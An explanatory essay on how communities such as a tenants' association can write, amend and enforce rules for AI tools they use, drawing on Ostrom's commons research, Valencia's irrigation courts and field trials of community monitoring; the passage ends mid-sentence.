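# How local communities can write and amend the rules for the AI tools they use

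## Commons research and the parts of an AI tool a community can control

Towns, tenants' groups, volunteer projects and online communities now use many tools built on AI models, such as chatbots that answer questions, bots that remove abusive posts and cameras that read number plates. Outside companies train most of these models and decide much of what the tools do before a community starts using them. A community that wants more say can look to research on commons, which are shared resources together with the rules their users make to manage them. For about four decades, scholars have recorded how herders, fishers and irrigators write, change and enforce rules for the things they share. It is less clear how much of this research applies to software that someone else owns.

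Suppose a tenants' association rents a chatbot for its website. Members ask it how to report a broken boiler, when the next meeting is, and whether the landlord may raise the rent twice in a year. One member asks whether to stop paying rent until the landlord deals with the damp, and the chatbot says yes, which could get the member evicted. The company that trained the model and the firm that sells the chatbot service have each made some choices about what legal advice it may give. The association's secretary may also have typed a paragraph of instructions when the service started, which perhaps nobody else has read. The members bear the consequences of these choices and may not know there were any to make.

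### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's answer

Much of the modern debate about commons goes back to a 1968 article in *Science* by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin. In the passage *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, Hardin pictures a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal collects all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. Everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from the extra grazing, so the herder's share of the loss is only a fraction of −1.

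In a hypothetical example, ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner 1 unit but does 3 units of damage. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.3 units, and so gains 0.7, while the group as a whole loses 2. An owner profits from adding a cow whenever the total damage is less than the gain multiplied by the number of herders, so in a larger group even a more destructive cow can be profitable for its owner. Every herder reasons the same way and keeps adding cows, so Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

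Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who later won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, answered that Hardin had described open access, a resource that anyone may use and no rule protects. Many real pastures, canals and fisheries instead have known members and rules about who may take what, and some have lasted for centuries. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) add that Hardin assumed herders who barely talk to one another and care only about their immediate interest, and that he offered only two remedies, private ownership and government control.

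In a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Hardin qualified his argument by separating "managed" from "unmanaged" commons. He accepted that stinting, a fixed limit on the number of animals each herder could graze, had saved some old English pastures, but he still doubted that informal pressure could hold a large group together. He wrote that in the colonies of the Hutterites, a religious community that shares its goods, shame keeps people contributing until a colony reaches about 150 people, then loses its effect. The entry gives no measurements to support that number, but an association of 2,000 households would still be unwise to rely on shame alone.

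In her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom argues that some users of a shared resource, but not all, put considerable time into devising workable rules. These users follow the rules as long as they believe most others do, monitor one another, and make personal sacrifices to punish offenders. Standard economic models of short-term self-interest predict none of this behaviour.

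She also looked for particular rules that went with success and found none, because the rules in lasting systems varied too much from place to place. What those systems did have in common was more general. In 1990 she set it out as eight design principles:

1. Clear boundaries mark out the resource and the people who may use it.
2. Rules about use suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they put in.
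3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who do the monitoring, of the resource and of its users, are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions apply to rule-breakers, starting small and rising with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
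8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance is nested, with local bodies running their own affairs inside larger ones.

One summary table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, adds to the seventh principle that users hold long-term rights to the resource. Tenants with a twelve-month software subscription have no such rights. The principles came from studies of small and fairly homogeneous groups, so Hess and Ostrom also warn against treating them as a recipe and recommend them as a starting point for investigation. Later researchers have used them in roughly that way in field trials and laboratories.

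### Three levels of rules

To apply the third principle, on changing the rules, a community has to know which rules it is changing. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) explains the vocabulary that Ostrom's research group developed for identifying such rules. IAD stands for Institutional Analysis and Development, the group's framework for comparing institutions. The guide separates three levels of choice, and the tenants' chatbot needs rules at all of them.

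Operational rules cover everyday conduct. The chatbot may explain how to report a repair but may not advise anyone to withhold rent. If a question concerns eviction, it must give the telephone number of a law centre. Members may not paste a neighbour's personal details into the chat.

Collective-choice rules set out who may change the operational rules, and how. The association might let an elected committee of five amend the chatbot's instructions by majority vote, after posting the new wording for a week. It might also let any twenty members call a general meeting to reverse the change.

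Constitutional rules determine who takes part in collective choice and who may change its procedures. They settle, for example, whether subtenants count as members, who elects the committee, and what majority can abolish it. These rules matter for a chatbot because a dispute about its answers can become a dispute about who had the right to vote on them.

In the opening example, the secretary held the password and so made the rules. A member could have complained about individual answers for months without addressing the underlying problem, which was that the association had no collective-choice rule for the chatbot. McGinnis also describes level-shifting, where people who lose at one level take the question to another. A member who cannot persuade the committee to allow advice on rent strikes may stand for election to it, or campaign to widen the membership. Changes at the deeper levels usually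 take more time and effort, which is partly a benefit because people can plan around stable rules.

Ostrom's school distinguishes rules on paper from the rules people use. In a village, the two differ because people ignore what they agreed. With a chatbot, they can also differ when nobody has ignored anything. The committee adopts a sentence and the secretary adds it to the chatbot's instructions, but the model still gives the wrong answer when a member phrases a question in an unexpected way. Voting on the wording doesn't ensure that the chatbot will follow it, so someone has to test the chatbot with awkward questions and read the replies.

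### What the association can change

An AI tool has several parts that a community might alter, and they differ a good deal in how much skill, money and outside consent they require. Roughly from easiest to hardest, they are:

1. Norms for members' own use. The association can ask members to check any legal answer with a human adviser and to keep other people's details out of the chat. It needs nobody's permission to do so. The chatbot's answers stay exactly as they were.
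2. The system prompt, which is the set of standing written instructions that a language model receives before a user's messages. If the seller lets customers edit it, one person can rewrite it in an afternoon and the change takes effect at once. Models usually follow such instructions but do not do so every time, and the model company's own rules normally take precedence over a customer's. A new sentence can also shift answers on unrelated topics, so the committee has to test more than the point it meant to fix.
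3. Documents and permissions. The documents are the material that the tool searches for answers, such as the repairs guide or the minutes of meetings. Permissions determine what it can reach and do: read the membership list, send email, log a repair. Somebody must keep the documents current, and permissions involve other systems and legal duties about personal data. They also give firmer control than the prompt. A chatbot that has no access to the arrears file cannot disclose it, whatever a user types.
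4. Fine-tuning, or further training that changes a model's behaviour by changing its internal parameters. The association would need a good set of example conversations, technical help, money and a supplier willing to allow it.
5. The supply contract. Here the association could ask for notice before the supplier replaces the model, access to conversation logs, limits on what happens to members' data, and a right to run its own tests. Every item needs the other side's agreement, and a small customer generally gets the standard terms.
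6. Ending use. Cancelling may take one letter, which makes it look like the easiest item here. The difficulty lies in what follows: the questions go back to the volunteers who used to answer them, and members lose a service they may have come to depend on. Where somebody else chose the tool, as when a landlord runs the chatbot or a police department runs the cameras, residents may have no power to end it at all.

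The order will not suit every community. An online group with two programmers may find fine-tuning easier than the tenants find editing their prompt, and an association whose supplier hides the system prompt has to begin with the contract. Much depends on how the developer released the model. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, arranges releases along a spectrum. At the closed end, customers use the model only through the developer's interface and never see its parameters. Gated releases give the parameters to approved parties under contract, and open-weight releases let anyone download, run and adapt them. According to Garrido-Merchán, governance at the closed end lies wholly with the developer, which is true of the model itself. But the tenants' tool also includes a prompt, some documents and a set of permissions, and a customer can control much of this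 without access to the parameters.

Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong suggests that a community does not need to own a resource to govern it. She and Edella Schlager split property into five rights that people can hold separately. The table shows how each right applies to the tenants' chatbot.

| Right | In a forest or fishery | In the association's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the area | Logging in |
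| Withdrawal | Harvesting timber or fish | Asking questions and using the answers |
| Management | Regulating use and making improvements | Editing the prompt, documents and permissions |
| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | Opening and closing members' accounts |
| Alienation | Selling or leasing the other rights | Reselling the service, which a supplier would normally forbid |

Schlager compared well-documented inshore fisheries and found that fishers with access, withdrawal and management rights could organise themselves. The right to exclude outsiders gave them more capacity to regulate and invest. The right to sell mattered less than earlier writers had claimed. Shui Yan Tang found a similar pattern in irrigation systems. Rights of access, withdrawal, management and exclusion made a substantial difference to long-term management, but full ownership was not crucial.

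Under this scheme the tenants seem well placed, since they hold four of the five rights. Their position is weakest on management, because the supplier shares that right and holds the larger part of it. The supplier can replace the chatbot's underlying model whenever it chooses, and instructions the committee tested carefully may then produce different answers. Fishers who agree on a closed season don't have to deal with a company that has this kind of control over the fish stock.

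### Who or what a sanction can reach

In an irrigation community, a farmer who breaks a rule receives the penalty. When something goes wrong with the tenants' chatbot, however, the association has to work out whether a member, the tool or the supplier caused the problem.

A member might paste a neighbour's medical letter into the chat, or get the chatbot to draft abusive messages to the caretaker. Commons practice applies easily here because the offender is a person who wants to stay in good standing. The committee can send a reminder, then suspend the account for a week, and close it if the member continues.

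The tool can also malfunction even when every member follows the rules. If the chatbot recommends a rent strike despite its instructions, the committee can reword them. If that fails, it can block the topic and pass such questions to a volunteer, then withdraw the chatbot's permission to send email, and finally suspend the service. Taking small steps lets members keep a useful tool while the committee finds out how serious the fault is. Some faults are too serious for this approach, and a chatbot that discloses arrears records should go offline the first time it does so. Withdrawing a permission works by removing the chatbot's ability to do the damage, since the chatbot doesn't learn from the sanction.

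The supplier may also replace the model without notice or keep members' conversations longer than it promised. The tenants' association can then complain in writing, withhold fees where the contract allows it, or decline to renew. The threat of losing money could in principle deter the supplier, but one estate's fees amount to very little. Nested governance would help here, because a national federation that bought chatbots for several hundred tenants' associations would have more bargaining power.

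A sanction aimed at the wrong target doesn't fix the problem. For example, the chatbot might have quoted last year's rent limit because nobody had replaced an old leaflet among its documents. Suspending the tool would then punish the members who use it, and the supplier would be right to reject a complaint. The association would need somebody to keep the leaflets up to date.

### Whether a chatbot is a commons at all

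The main objection to borrowing from Ostrom is that using a chatbot does not use it up. Her school classifies goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (subtractability) and by how hard it is to keep people out. A pasture is subtractable and hard to fence, which makes it a common-pool resource. The tenants' chatbot has neither feature, because a member who asks one more question takes nothing from the neighbours, and the secretary can close an account in a minute. In McGinnis's scheme it is a toll good, also known as a club good, like a journal subscription. Hardin's arithmetic therefore does not apply, and if the eight principles exist to prevent overuse, it is hard to see how they would help the association.

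The one literal exception is a fixed monthly allowance. Suppliers often charge by volume, and an association that buys such an allowance creates a small common pool. One member who feeds in hundreds of pages of tenancy law can use up everybody's share by the tenth of the month. Stinting would work well there, but it would only control the budget, not what the chatbot may say.

Hess and Ostrom met the same objection when they extended commons research to knowledge. They grant that most knowledge is not used up, and that useful knowledge often does more good the more people share it. They still count it as a commons because people use it jointly and face familiar problems such as free riding, congestion, pollution and degradation. Garrido-Merchán puts their point in terms of upkeep, arguing that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that curating, documenting and hosting it takes labour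 and equipment, which are limited. In the association, somebody has to update the leaflets, read a sample of conversations and help the members whom the chatbot misled. Three or four volunteers can easily run out of attention for this work. Members can also lose trust in the chatbot, since a few bad answers about eviction may be enough to make them stop asking or ignore the good answers. Exhausted attention and lost trust are additions to Hess and Ostrom's list of threats, though they do say that self-governing commons need plenty of social capital, meaning social networks and the habits of mutual help that grow from them.

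A different reply follows from Ostrom's account of why rule-making is difficult. She treats overuse as only the first dilemma. Writing rules is the second, because everyone benefits from good rules whether or not they helped write them, and enforcing the rules is the third for the same reason. A tool that can't be used up removes only the first dilemma. Every tenant gains if someone spends Sunday testing the chatbot's answers on eviction, but every tenant would prefer that someone else did it. These remaining dilemmas seem a better basis for the comparison than any likeness between a chatbot and a field. They also suggest that the commons research most likely to carry over is on how groups get people to help make the rules and do the checking.

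Hess and Ostrom leave it to further research whether principles from small, homogeneous groups apply to something as large and complex as the knowledge commons. In *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons*, Hess (2012) still listed among the gaps in the field that nobody had tested the principles of local commons against global ones. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, welcomes the analogy but insists that knowledge commons differ fundamentally from traditional ones. A tenants' association is small and local, so on the question of scale it may be an easier case than the ones these writers had in mind.

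The supplier is a harder problem because tenants can't restore a model it has withdrawn by limiting their use, as herders can let a pasture recover by grazing it less for a season. The upkeep argument also leaves out harms unrelated to depletion. A tenant who loses a flat after bad advice has been wronged even if the other 1,999 households are satisfied with the service, and a caretaker whom the chatbot defames may not belong to the association.

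A further objection is that a fine gives a model no reason to behave differently. In Ostrom's cases, sanctions make cheating less attractive and reassure everyone else that they are not fools for complying. Developers can change a model's parameters by penalising its outputs during training, but this is closer to repair than to deterrence. Correcting the tool may still reassure members, though less strongly. If they see the committee act on a bad answer within a day, they have more reason to report the next one, and perhaps to follow the rules that apply to them.

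### Sanctions in existing AI commons

Groups that already share AI resources have made little progress with sanctions either. In a June 2026 article, Garrido-Merchán classifies such arrangements along two axes. The first covers five layers of resources that AI depends on: data, computing power, models, energy, and knowledge and evaluation, which includes benchmarks and open software. The second covers Ostrom's eight principles, treated as functions that an institution may or may not perform. Garrido-Merchán rates the maturity of each of the forty resulting combinations on a four-point scale.

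Data is the most evenly developed layer of the grid, helped by established legal forms such as trusts and cooperatives. Monitoring is strong for computing power and models. The least developed parts are the whole energy layer and, across all layers, graduated sanctions. Often the only penalty available is exclusion. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of hospitals that train a shared model by federated learning, where each trains on its own patient records and shares only the resulting model updates. If one hospital contributes corrupted updates, the others can do little except expel it. Volunteer projects that maintain benchmarks and software libraries have similarly few options against companies that take a great deal and contribute nothing.

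These ratings are one scholar's qualitative reading of the published literature, and the article calls the grid "a map, not a measurement". It does not count the institutions that lack graduated sanctions or compare how institutions fare with and without them. It also classifies resources that groups hold in common, whereas the tenants rent a finished product and pool none of the five layers. Garrido-Merchán also argues more broadly that a group which governs a single layer remains exposed at all the others. This does apply to the tenants, because an association that controls its prompt and its documents is still exposed to whatever happens to the model.

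The tenants may be better able than the hospitals to impose sanctions, at least on each other. The association knows its members by name and can suspend a login for a week and then restore it, so a graduated series of mild penalties would be very easy to set up. But it can only complain about the supplier or leave, unless the contract provides for withheld fees or some other intermediate penalty.

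## The irrigation communities of Valencia

A tenants' association that wants to start with mild penalties has a long-standing precedent in eastern Spain. Farmers there have shared scarce river water through canals since at least the Middle Ages, and for much of that time the fines for stealing it seem to have been very small. Ostrom (1990) made these canals one of her main examples in *Governing the commons*, relying on Thomas Glick's history of medieval Valencia and a study of the modern canals by Arthur Maass and R. L. Anderson.

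The huerta, the irrigated land around the city of Valencia, covers about 16,000 hectares, and most of its farms are smaller than one hectare. Little rain falls, so the farmers depend on the river Turia, which feeds eight main canals. Each canal has its own community of irrigators and its own written ordinances. In a dry season, a farmer can save a crop by stealing water for one night, and has the chance to do so every couple of weeks.

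### How the water moves

The right to water belongs to the land, and a farm's share depends on its size. When the river is low, as it usually is, the farms along a side channel take water in a fixed order, generally from the head of the channel to the tail. Each farmer in turn opens a gate and takes as much water as the crops need. There is no time limit, but wasting water is forbidden. Anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives must wait for the next rotation. If the flow passes to another channel before everyone has irrigated, the next round begins where the last one stopped. Farmers can therefore count on getting enough water, but they can't know exactly when it will come.

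The community's officials can declare two other conditions. In times of abundance, farmers take water whenever there is some in the canal. In extraordinary drought, the crops in most need come first, and farmers must water only those crops and shorten their turns. If the drought goes on, the canal's elected head, the syndic, increasingly decides how long each farm may keep its gate open. A dam completed in 1951 has made the drought rules less necessary, but they remain in place, so the community doesn't have to write new ones during a drought.

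Neighbouring huertas settled on different rules. In Murcia and Orihuela each farm has a fixed period at the gate, so farmers know when they will get water but not how much. Alicante lets people trade water rights, which its irrigation community issues on paper in amounts from an hour of water down to a third of a minute. Ostrom reports Maass and Anderson's finding that Alicante's system was the most efficient of these and Valencia's the least. But Garrido (2011), in *Governing scarcity*, concluded that before the 1950s farmers used water more efficiently, and shared it more fairly, where nobody could sell it separately from land. An expert who advised Valencia to copy Alicante might therefore have made things worse.

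### The Thursday court

Every two or three years, the landowners on a canal elect the syndic and an executive committee with members from each part of the canal. The syndic must own and farm land that the canal serves. He appoints the guards and ditch-riders who patrol the canal, and he can impose fines and settle disputes on the spot. Anyone who objects can take the matter to the Water Tribunal, or Tribunal de las Aguas, within the week.

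If a farmer takes water on the wrong day, the canal's guard summons the farmer for the following Thursday, according to the procedure described in the Tribunal de las Aguas' *Operation*. At noon the syndics of the eight canals sit outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia cathedral, and a bailiff calls the accused from each canal in turn. The guard presents the case or introduces the neighbour who complained, and the president then asks the accused to respond. Everybody speaks for themselves, in Valencian, without lawyers or documents. Either side can call witnesses or ask the court to inspect the field. The syndics ask questions and decide immediately, in front of the parties.

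The syndic of the canal concerned takes no part in the decision. If the accused farms on the right bank of the river, syndics from the left bank propose the verdict, and vice versa. The court decides only on guilt, since the ordinances of the farmer's canal set the penalty and that canal's syndic carries it out. A register records the names, the canal, the complaint, the verdict and the date. The court can also try canal employees, syndics, and outsiders who damage the system.

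According to a leaflet from the Tribunal de las Aguas (2026), the judges are unpaid, and the accused owes only the travel costs of the guards or bailiff, apart from any penalty. The court's rulings cannot be appealed, which is easier to accept because the usual penalty is small and the court cannot take away anyone's land.

After the hearings, the syndics meet privately to discuss how far to open the canals, a matter on which they answer to a state water commissioner. The irrigators therefore judge offences themselves but share control of the river with the state. The Tribunal de las Aguas still sits, and in October 2025 it announced its first woman judge.

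### Why watching is cheap

A farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open longer. The next farmer would like to start early, and is probably already working near the canal to avoid missing the water. Each can see what the other is doing without extra effort, and Ostrom describes this monitoring as a by-product of taking turns. Farmers who are waiting can also watch the ditch-riders, whose wages they pay. The syndic supervises the ditch-riders and can lose the post if water goes to the wrong people.

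By watching, a farmer also learns whether the others are complying, and so whether it still makes sense to comply. Ostrom calls this conditional obedience "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. On this account, seeing no violations gives the farmer a reason to keep complying, whereas earlier theorists had treated a watch that found none as wasted effort.

In the huertas, the next farmer in line for water had a reason to watch the farmer ahead. A member who gets bad advice about eviction from the tenants' chatbot gets it in private, with no neighbour there who has a reason to check it. Even in the huertas, neighbours did not do all the monitoring, as the surviving fine books show.

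### The fine books of Castellón

The detailed records come from Castellón, whose huerta worked in nearly the same way as Valencia's. Its books for two years survive and list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 percent of the offences were attempts to get water illegally. The others caused other kinds of harm, such as flooding a road or a neighbour's fallow field, or wasting water.

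Ostrom used these figures to estimate how often people obeyed the rules. Castellón had roughly 1,000 households. If a rotation took two weeks, each household had about 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, or about 25,000 in total. The books record about 200 illegal takings a year, which is 0.8 percent of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2 percent.

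This estimate depends heavily on what counts as a chance to steal. Stealing water is mostly tempting when crops are dry. If that happened in only four rotations a year, there were 4,000 serious temptations, and 200 thefts would be 5 percent of them. There was also one recorded theft a year for every five households. Compliance still looks high for people whose harvest was at stake, though less astonishing than it does at a theft rate of 0.8 percent.

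The ordinances allowed heavy fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. The accuser received one-third of each fine and the syndic two-thirds. About two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again. Among the repeat offenders, 41 percent had two entries and 12 percent had more than five. One man made five accusations of theft in 1486 and faced thirteen, and ten of those eighteen cases arose from a feud between two families.

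A fine of a few pennies can't have made theft unprofitable when the stolen water might save a crop. In Ostrom's explanation, getting caught mattered more than the fine. It stopped the theft, hurt the offender's reputation somewhat, and showed that other thieves were likely to be caught too. Many offenders normally followed the rules and had given in to temptation during a bad week. A heavy fine could have left them resentful and less willing to comply afterwards, and the neighbour who reported them might be equally desperate the next summer. Small fines also kept the guards on reasonable terms with the farmers.

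This is plausible, but the books don't contain enough evidence to confirm it. Perhaps most people obeyed for other reasons, which allowed officials to be lenient. Ostrom has no similar huerta with heavy fines to compare with Castellón, and she doesn't report whether repeat offenders there paid higher fines, which is an important part of graduated sanctions.

Her clearest examples of rising penalties come from Japanese mountain villages, where penalties ranged from giving the patrolman some cash or sake to banishment. In the village of Hirano, a patrolman found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed common land. They believed the headman had set the opening date too late to save their vegetables. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. A rule that so many people break at once probably needs to be reviewed.

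### Who made the rules

Later historians accept only part of this picture. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) compares it with research published since the 1980s. He agrees that the canals had a great deal of local autonomy and that penalties usually stayed low, but he disputes that ordinary farmers were in charge. Only landowners could vote, and well into the twentieth century landlords in the city owned much of Valencia's huerta. Tenants eventually worked more than three-quarters of the farmland. They opened the gates and waited for the water, but they could influence the rules only through their landlords, if at all.

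Even a formal vote could give landowners little power. On the canal at Alzira, south of the city, ordinances of 1620 gave every owner of irrigated land a place in the assembly, however small the plot. Around that time, people complained that ten or twelve men shared out all the offices. In 1767 the king, Charles III, acknowledged that town councillors had monopolised the canal's government for half a century. They had even ordered unnecessary canal cleaning to collect more daily allowances.

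*Not only peasants* (2017) goes further and concludes that these communities are not valid examples of self-government or of institutional continuity. In 1493, for instance, the Favara canal's community appointed three deputies, all of them knights and lords. The article also corrects Ostrom, who opens her account with a 1435 meeting at which 84 irrigators approved written regulations, and treats it as a founding moment. It was an ordinary meeting, unusual in that its minutes survived. *La distribución tradicional del agua del río Turia entre las acequias* (Esquilache, 2021) argues that the division of the river among the eight canals dates from the late Middle Ages, not from the Islamic period as Glick believed.

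In *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011), Samuel Garrido checked the canals against all eight of Ostrom's design principles and found that some were missing at times. According to Garrido, most Spanish specialists do not accept that the irrigators themselves could change the ordinances. He still considers Ostrom's theory very helpful for understanding how the canals worked.

These corrections most weaken the third principle, on changing the rules. They weaken the argument about monitoring much less, because owners and tenants had the same reason to keep watch while waiting their turn. They also mean that a system can run for centuries with orderly turns and low fines while most of its users have no vote. A community that judged its AI rules only by how long they lasted could also end up with rules that most users have no vote on.

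### A fishery that failed

Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. As Ostrom tells it, the government then encouraged some local fishers to build bigger trawlers, and it rarely enforced the rule that kept trawlers three miles from the shore. The first trawlers did well and attracted more boats, until the fleet was spending more on fishing than it earned. The total catch stayed about the same, but each boat had to work harder for its share. A local cooperative tried to settle the conflicts and failed. By 1983 it had disappeared, and about 400 fishers were competing with charter boats, spear-fishers and many amateurs.

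Seven of the eight principles were missing. Fishers needed licences, but nobody limited the number, so the fishery had no real boundary. No local rules shared out the fish, and the fishers had no forum for writing any. The ministry responsible for fishing rules employed nobody to enforce them, which left the job to the coast guard and the rural police. There were no graduated sanctions, and no nested system linked local rules to national ones. After the cooperative failed, there was also no cheap way to settle disputes, so a small-boat fisher with a complaint about a trawler close to the shore had no equivalent of Valencia's Thursday court. Ostrom rates the one remaining principle, recognition of the fishers' right to organise, as weak.

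Group size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Castellón had more households than Bodrum had fishers. Ostrom partly blames conflicting interests. The farmers along a channel all wanted water from it, but in Bodrum trawlers, small boats and charter operators used different equipment, and almost any limit would have favoured one group over another.

### The trouble with studying survivors

Ostrom says she chose the Spanish canals, along with cases from Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines, because they had lasted. If a hundred medieval canals all fined thieves lightly, ninety might still collapse because the river shifted or a lord seized the water. A researcher who visited only the other ten would find light fines everywhere and might decide that light fines had kept the canals going, even though the ninety that collapsed had them too.

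Failures such as Bodrum are therefore a necessary part of the evidence. None of the failed cases in Ostrom's book had more than three of the principles. But she had drawn up the principles to summarise what the survivors shared, so the survivors were bound to fit them. Failure may also be the cause of missing principles, because a fishery can lose its institutions as it fails. Bodrum had a cooperative that tried to settle disputes, and it might have scored a little better in 1975 than in 1983. With so many principles missing at once, it is impossible to tell which gap mattered most.

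The book's groundwater cases from southern California are more informative. Three basins there had only two of the principles while their users were pumping too much water. After the users reorganised, the basins had all eight, and the new institutions had lasted 30 to 40 years by the time Ostrom wrote. This compares the same places before and after, though other things may have changed too. In the Mojave Desert, users had a recognised right to organise, a way of changing the rules and access to courts, but they kept overpumping. They couldn't agree on whether they shared one basin or several.

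Peris-Albentosa suggests that Valencia's canal communities also owe much of their long record to an early start. They formed when central government was too weak to run the water, and by the time the state was stronger they had already shown that they could do the job. Ostrom called the principles "quite speculative" in 1990 and asked for more cases, and other researchers have since tested them statistically and experimentally.

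### What the system depended on

Membership on the canals was stable. The right to water stayed with particular fields, and Ostrom notes that families farmed the same plots for generations and expected their children to inherit them. The same neighbours also met at the same gates every few weeks, so anyone who cheated would still need their goodwill later. A tenants' association has some of this stability and repeated contact, although people move out. An online group whose members can return under a new name has much less.

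Farmers could also see breaches from the next field, such as water in the wrong ditch or a gate left open too long. The association could make wrong AI answers a little easier to see by letting members share doubtful ones with a few volunteers, but it would have to protect members' privacy, and many people would not realise that an answer was wrong.

Finally, the authorities mostly left the irrigators alone, though they could intervene, as they did in Alicante. The crown took over the dam there in 1739 and kept it until 1840, and farmers waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officers. Peris-Albentosa explains that elsewhere the crown mainly wanted the taxes from irrigated harvests, and it had too few officials to manage hundreds of gates. A chatbot supplier can change its model without any local staff.

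## Field trials and laboratory tests of monitoring and sanctions

Cases that Ostrom did not use to draw up her principles test them better than Valencia does. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 later studies that evaluated the principles, some without mentioning Ostrom's list. They scored each study's support from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from writers who had few cases of their own.

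For each of the 77 cases in the detailed studies, Cox and colleagues recorded which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Many accounts lack information on some principles, so the totals in the table differ from row to row.

| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
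| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitors of any kind | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Nested governance | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Each principle was associated with success more often than not, though the result for nested governance could more easily be due to chance. The most striking row in the table concerns whom the monitors answer to. At Jylachitti in Nepal, households paid two forest guards out of their own contributions and supervised them. At Dhulikhel, also in Nepal, the local authorities paid the guards and residents had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people there were taking too much timber. A tenants' association that relied on the supplier's staff to check its chatbot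 would be closer to the Dhulikhel arrangement.

### Why the case studies can't settle it

These figures are correlations, and the same author usually described both the rules and the outcome. Someone who knows that a forest is thriving may look harder for good institutions in the village beside it. Cox and colleagues followed each author's judgement wherever it conflicted with theirs, which kept their own bias out of the coding but preserved the authors' bias.

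The condition of a forest can also affect whether villagers hire guards. Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without. They concluded that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble. An earlier study by Agrawal and Yadama, in Kumaon in the Indian Himalaya, had found the opposite, with better forests where villages hired a guard for more months of the year. A village can't predict from either correlation what would happen if it hired a guard.

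Several critics also thought the list left out important things, such as trust between neighbours, or a new road to market that makes people less dependent on the forest. Others objected to the emphasis on boundaries, since herders in the Sahel share overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access as they go. Critics also worried that a principle might exist only on paper. In Maharashtra, in western India, three forest communities all had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the successful one strictly applied them. An association could likewise give its members a vote on the chatbot's instructions and still leave every decision to the secretary. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and recommend reading the principles as making success more likely, not certain.

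### Monitoring in 747 communities

In a randomised trial, chance decides which villages receive monitors, so the villages with monitors should start out with forests in much the same condition as the others, and a later difference probably comes from the monitoring. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues published the results of six such trials in 2021, in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others.

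| Country | Resource | Main threat | With monitoring | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

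According to Purohit's policy brief of the same title, the organisers began with workshops everywhere except China, usually led by a non-governmental organisation and local people. In all six countries they selected and trained monitors and gave them incentives to keep reporting. The monitors checked the well, river or forest for at least a year, and residents learned the results from leaflets, posters or meetings. At most sites, a body responsible for managing the resource also received the reports.

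Depending on the site, the researchers measured the electricity used by well pumps, the concentration of pollutants in the water, or the loss of forest. They also surveyed residents about the resource at the end. Across the six trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource, and residents became more satisfied with it and knew more about it. Slough and colleagues call all of these effects modest. An average across pump electricity, pollution and tree cover has no natural unit, so a village can't use it to predict how many trees or litres of water monitoring would save.

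The effects also varied and, according to Purohit, were largest where overuse was most acute. Monitoring had no consistent effect on what the researchers called stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of damaging behaviour and willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attributed to differences in the countries' existing institutions. This may be right, but the two countries also differed in who was cutting down the trees, and with only six sites it is hard to tell which differences mattered.

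In five of the countries, at least 80 percent of the communities did some monitoring in every quarter of the year. Brazil did much worse. The partner organisations there had a weaker local presence, and some communities couldn't use the instruments for measuring water levels. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, a follow-up study of the 80 monitored communities, found that uptake was less likely where leaders, or residents more broadly, had trouble coordinating. Groundwater is also difficult to see and measure, so it resembles a chatbot's private conversations more than a forest does.

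The trials tested monitors together with training, incentives and regular reports, and any of these could have produced part of the effect. The package common to the trials did not include new fines, so the gains apparently did not depend on them. A tenants' association could copy most of the package by training two members to test the chatbot each month, paying them a little, and reading out the results at the next meeting. The trials don't show how long such an arrangement would last, particularly after the money ran out.

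### What a penalty has to outweigh

The usual starting point for thinking about penalties is a simple inequality. Let *g* be what a person gains by cheating, *p* the probability of getting caught, and *F* the penalty. Someone who cares only about the expected payoff will obey if

*p × F > g*.

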